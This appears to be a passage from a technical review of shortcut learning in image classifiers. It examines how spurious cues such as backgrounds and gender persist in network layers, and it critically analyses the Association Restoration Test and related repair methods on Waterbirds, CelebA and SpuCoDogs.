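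A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on Waterbirds had an error rate of 2.1% after clean training and 18.2% after skewed training. When only the last layer learned from clean data, about a third of the 16-point difference remained. Across the twelve combinations of dataset and architecture in the main results, the last layer accounted for 67% to 88% of the extra error, and most of the rest came from the block before it. This is consistent with Kirichenko and colleagues' claim that the last layer causes most of the failure, but retraining that layer alone cannot be expected to remove the error from earlier layers, which was up to a third of the extra error.

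The networks encoded the cues before the last layer, the watermark mostly in the middle blocks and gender mostly in the block just before the last layer. No single block accounted for the whole effect. In the ResNet-18 with the watermark, replacing one skewed block with a clean one removed up to 66% of the extra error, and the reductions from replacing each of the six blocks separately added up to 144%. Placing one skewed block in an otherwise clean network produced at most 5% of the extra error. The effect therefore depends on interactions between blocks.

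### The Association Restoration Test

Lu and Ji's Association Restoration Test (ART), from July 2026, examines what the last layer can still do with a cue that remains in the activations. They trained ResNet-50 networks on Waterbirds, CelebA and SpuCoDogs, in which small dogs usually appear indoors and big dogs outdoors. Besides ordinary training, they tested these methods:

- *Balanced Retrain*, which starts from ImageNet weights and trains only on group-balanced data, so the network never meets the correlation;
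- three known ways of reducing reliance on a cue, which are group DRO, last-layer retraining and Just Train Twice;
- four methods adapted from machine unlearning, a field that tries to make networks forget particular examples or classes. Lu and Ji changed the target, so that A-NegGrad+, A-SCRUB, A-SalUn and A-SSD make the cue harder to predict within each class while trying to preserve accuracy on the label.

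They freeze each trained network and apply the test to the 2,048 activations that enter the last layer:

1. For each class $c$, subtract the class average $\mu_c$ from the activations and remove half of what lies along the line between the two class averages. This reduces the influence of the label.
2. Take the difference between the averages for the two cue values, such as waterbirds over water and over land, and scale it to length 1. This is the direction $u_c$.
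3. Discard $u_c$ if the two groups are less than half a standard deviation apart along it or if either has fewer than 20 examples.
4. Amplify each test image's own component along the direction,

$$h' = h + \beta\,\langle h-\mu_c,\,u_c\rangle\,u_c,$$

with β = 2, and give the result to the original last layer.

The test uses each image's true label to choose the direction. With predicted labels, the effects were smaller but still substantial.

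Lu and Ji call β = 2 a stress test, and it is severe for the imaginary bird classifier. If 95% of waterbirds are over water, the average background value for the class is +0.9. A waterbird over land has a value of −1, which is 1.9 below average. Setting β = 2 moves the value twice that distance further from the average, to −4.8, and the score falls from 4 to 0.2. The classifier barely gets the picture right, even though the bird originally had five times the background's weight. On CelebA, the average drop in worst-group accuracy grew from 4.2 points at β = 0.25 to 32.2 at β = 2.

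### Where the three measures disagree

The disagreement is clearest on CelebA, because most of the methods start from about the same worst-group accuracy. The conflict shortcut rate is again the share of conflict images that get the label the cue points to. The values after restoration follow from the published changes.

| Method (CelebA) | Worst-group accuracy, before | After restoration | Conflict shortcut rate, before | After restoration |
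|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.7% | 13.9% | 13.6% | 30.8% |
| Balanced Retrain | 80.6% | 77.9% | 15.3% | 25.1% |
| Group DRO | 82.6% | 58.9% | 16.6% | 28.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 81.7% | 57.2% | 15.3% | 30.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 78.5% | 51.7% | 10.8% | 29.2% |
| A-NegGrad+ | 81.8% | 46.1% | 17.4% | 36.4% |
| A-SCRUB | 57.2% | 24.4% | 13.7% | 33.5% |
| A-SalUn | 82.8% | 53.9% | 16.7% | 34.4% |
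| A-SSD | 81.1% | 33.3% | 18.3% | 39.7% |

A-SSD and Balanced Retrain are equally good by worst-group accuracy but 45 points apart after restoration. Probe accuracy, by contrast, was nearly the same for repaired and unrepaired networks. Within each class, a linear probe predicted gender with 77.6% accuracy after ordinary training and 77.4% on average after the seven repair methods. The figures were 85.0% and 84.6% on Waterbirds, and 95.1% and 95.2% on SpuCoDogs. Last-layer retraining cannot change probe accuracy because it leaves the activations unchanged.

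On SpuCoDogs, restoration lowered worst-group accuracy from 70.6% to 34.4% for A-NegGrad+ and from 68.0% to 23.6% for A-SalUn. Group DRO's fell only from 85.6% to 74.8%, and its conflict shortcut rate fell by 4 points instead of rising. Group DRO is the clearest case of what Lu and Ji call functional decoupling, in which the cue is readable but the last layer makes little use of it.

Their rough rule is to call a restoration effect substantial if worst-group accuracy falls by more than 15 points. This rule fails when accuracy is already too low to fall that far. On Waterbirds, the ordinarily trained network's worst-group accuracy fell only 7.3 points, from 11.8% to 4.5%, while its conflict shortcut rate rose from 53% to 89%.

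Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. With two classes, every error on a conflict image follows the cue, so worst-group accuracy can't exceed 100% minus the conflict shortcut rate. For last-layer retraining on Waterbirds, the figures after restoration imply a worst-group accuracy of 72.1% and a conflict shortcut rate of 55.4%, but that rate would limit the accuracy to 44.6%. Depending on which figure is wrong, the restoration effect is either modest or very large. Just Train Twice on SpuCoDogs has the same problem even before restoration, and Balanced Retrain on CelebA exceeds the limit by 3 points after it. An error of that size is unlikely to explain the large differences between A-SSD and Balanced Retrain.

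### What the restoration measures

Lu and Ji repeated the test with random directions and with directions calculated from shuffled cue labels. On average, these directions lowered worst-group accuracy by at most 1.2 points. But a random direction in a space of 2,048 dimensions usually captures very little of the variation between images, so amplifying it barely changes the activations.

A more demanding comparison used the direction between the two class averages. On Waterbirds, this direction lowered worst-group accuracy by 18.0 points, slightly more than the 16.5 for the cue's direction, but it raised the conflict shortcut rate by only 2.5 points, compared with 35.5 for the cue's direction. A fall in worst-group accuracy is therefore not specific to the cue, and the evidence for restoration comes mainly from the errors on conflict images.

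The result also depends on how much of the label direction Lu and Ji remove in the first step. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 38.7 points when they removed none of it and 1.9 when they removed all of it. One explanation is that the amplified direction partly represents hair colour, for example because blond men's hair looks different from blond women's. Another is that the class averages differ in gender as well as hair, so removing the direction between them removes the cue too. The drop in accuracy can't distinguish these explanations.

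Because the last layer is linear, the test is less able to reveal a dormant cue than its name suggests. Let $d_c$ be the difference between the average activations for the two backgrounds within class $c$. The average difference in the network's scores is then $v\cdot d_c$. If the first step removes none of the label direction, $u_c$ is $d_c$ scaled to length 1, so amplifying it can change the score only if $v\cdot d_c$ is not zero, which means the average scores for the two backgrounds already differ. If the first step removes half of the label direction, this relation is approximate.

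A strong restoration effect therefore mostly shows, in magnified form, the network's remaining reliance on the cue, which is often too weak to change the label. This makes it more relevant to what happens when the cue is fully replaced than a test of availability alone. In Waterbirds, where birds and backgrounds are paired artificially, it is evidence that swapping the background would still change the score. The inference is weaker in CelebA because men and women differ in other ways.

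Lu and Ji tried to repair the A-NegGrad+ network for Waterbirds by retraining only its last layer, using both ordinary and restored activations. This lowered the conflict shortcut rate after restoration from 86.5% to 23.3%, although the rest of the network still contained information about the background, which confirms how much depends on the last layer. On CelebA, the same repair lowered worst-group accuracy, measured before restoration, from 81.8% to 50.6%.

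They also added date stamps to pictures of skin lesions, mostly those showing melanoma. Restoring this cue lowered worst-group accuracy by 31.8 points for last-layer retraining, while accuracy for Balanced Retrain stayed largely stable.

### Does a restorable cue mean that replacement has failed?

The argument for this inference is that a stored cue can return when training continues or the data change. Qiu and colleagues found that neurons for the cue persisted after their Boolean networks had learned the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues' repaired networks differ from the originals only in the last layer, so further training on correlated data might undo the repair. In Park and colleagues' experiment with added textures, a single epoch of such training removed most of the earlier benefit.

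In Izmailov and colleagues' group DRO experiments on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.7% at the best checkpoint but 68.5% at the end of training, and training a new last layer then raised it to 88.2%. These results suggest that networks may start to give more weight to the cue late in training while preserving the core feature. Memorisation could also contribute, because a network that has memorised the 56 training images of waterbirds over land gains little from classifying them by the bird.

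The argument against inferring use from a successful probe is that any rich set of features contains much information the network doesn't use. A network trained on millions of photographs can distinguish lakes from forests before it is trained on Waterbirds. Without a baseline from a network that wasn't trained on the correlation, finding the background in the activations is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it.

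Izmailov and colleagues provide such a baseline for probes by testing the same networks before and after training on the correlated data. On Waterbirds, training did not make the background consistently more or less readable, and on CelebA it made gender less readable in many of the networks. On MultiNLI, the probe's worst-group accuracy for negation rose from 69.9% to 83.6% in the language model BERT-Base but only from 66.4% to 68.3% in DeBERTa-Large. Pretraining alone would make the Waterbirds background readable, so its readability is no evidence that the network has kept a shortcut. BERT's increase shows that training made negation easier to read, but not that the output depends on it.

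Balanced Retrain is a baseline for restoration. On CelebA it started from nearly the same worst-group accuracy as last-layer retraining but lost only 2.7 points, while last-layer retraining lost 24.5. Rich features alone don't explain that difference. However, Balanced Retrain's conflict shortcut rate rose by 9.8 points, not much less than group DRO's 12.3, so part of the rise may come from the test itself or from an association learned in pretraining. Lu and Ji's published probe averages leave out Balanced Retrain, so they don't show whether gender was equally readable in it.

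Even networks trained without the correlation can be sensitive to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues' network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds had a worst-group accuracy of 75.2% on ordinary pictures, about the same as the 73.8% after training at λ = 0.95. The unfamiliar scenery was probably enough to lower its accuracy. A repaired network should therefore be compared with a baseline trained on the same kinds of background in balanced proportions.

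To test whether a stored cue makes a shortcut easier to relearn, a researcher could train a repaired network and a baseline on the same correlated data and record how quickly each starts to follow the cue. The localisation study comes close to providing the baseline half of this comparison. When a ResNet-18's earlier blocks were trained on clean Waterbirds data and only the last layer was trained on skewed data, the error rate on clean images rose by less than 0.1 points. It rose by 16 points when the earlier blocks were also trained on skewed data. Features that merely contain the background therefore led to few extra errors when the last layer was trained on skewed data, even at λ ≈ 0.996.

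The study measured only errors, so the last layer may still have used the background. At that correlation strength, the two-feature model predicts a best cue weight of at least ½ ln 255 ≈ 2.8, and a weight of that size can leave every predicted label unchanged.
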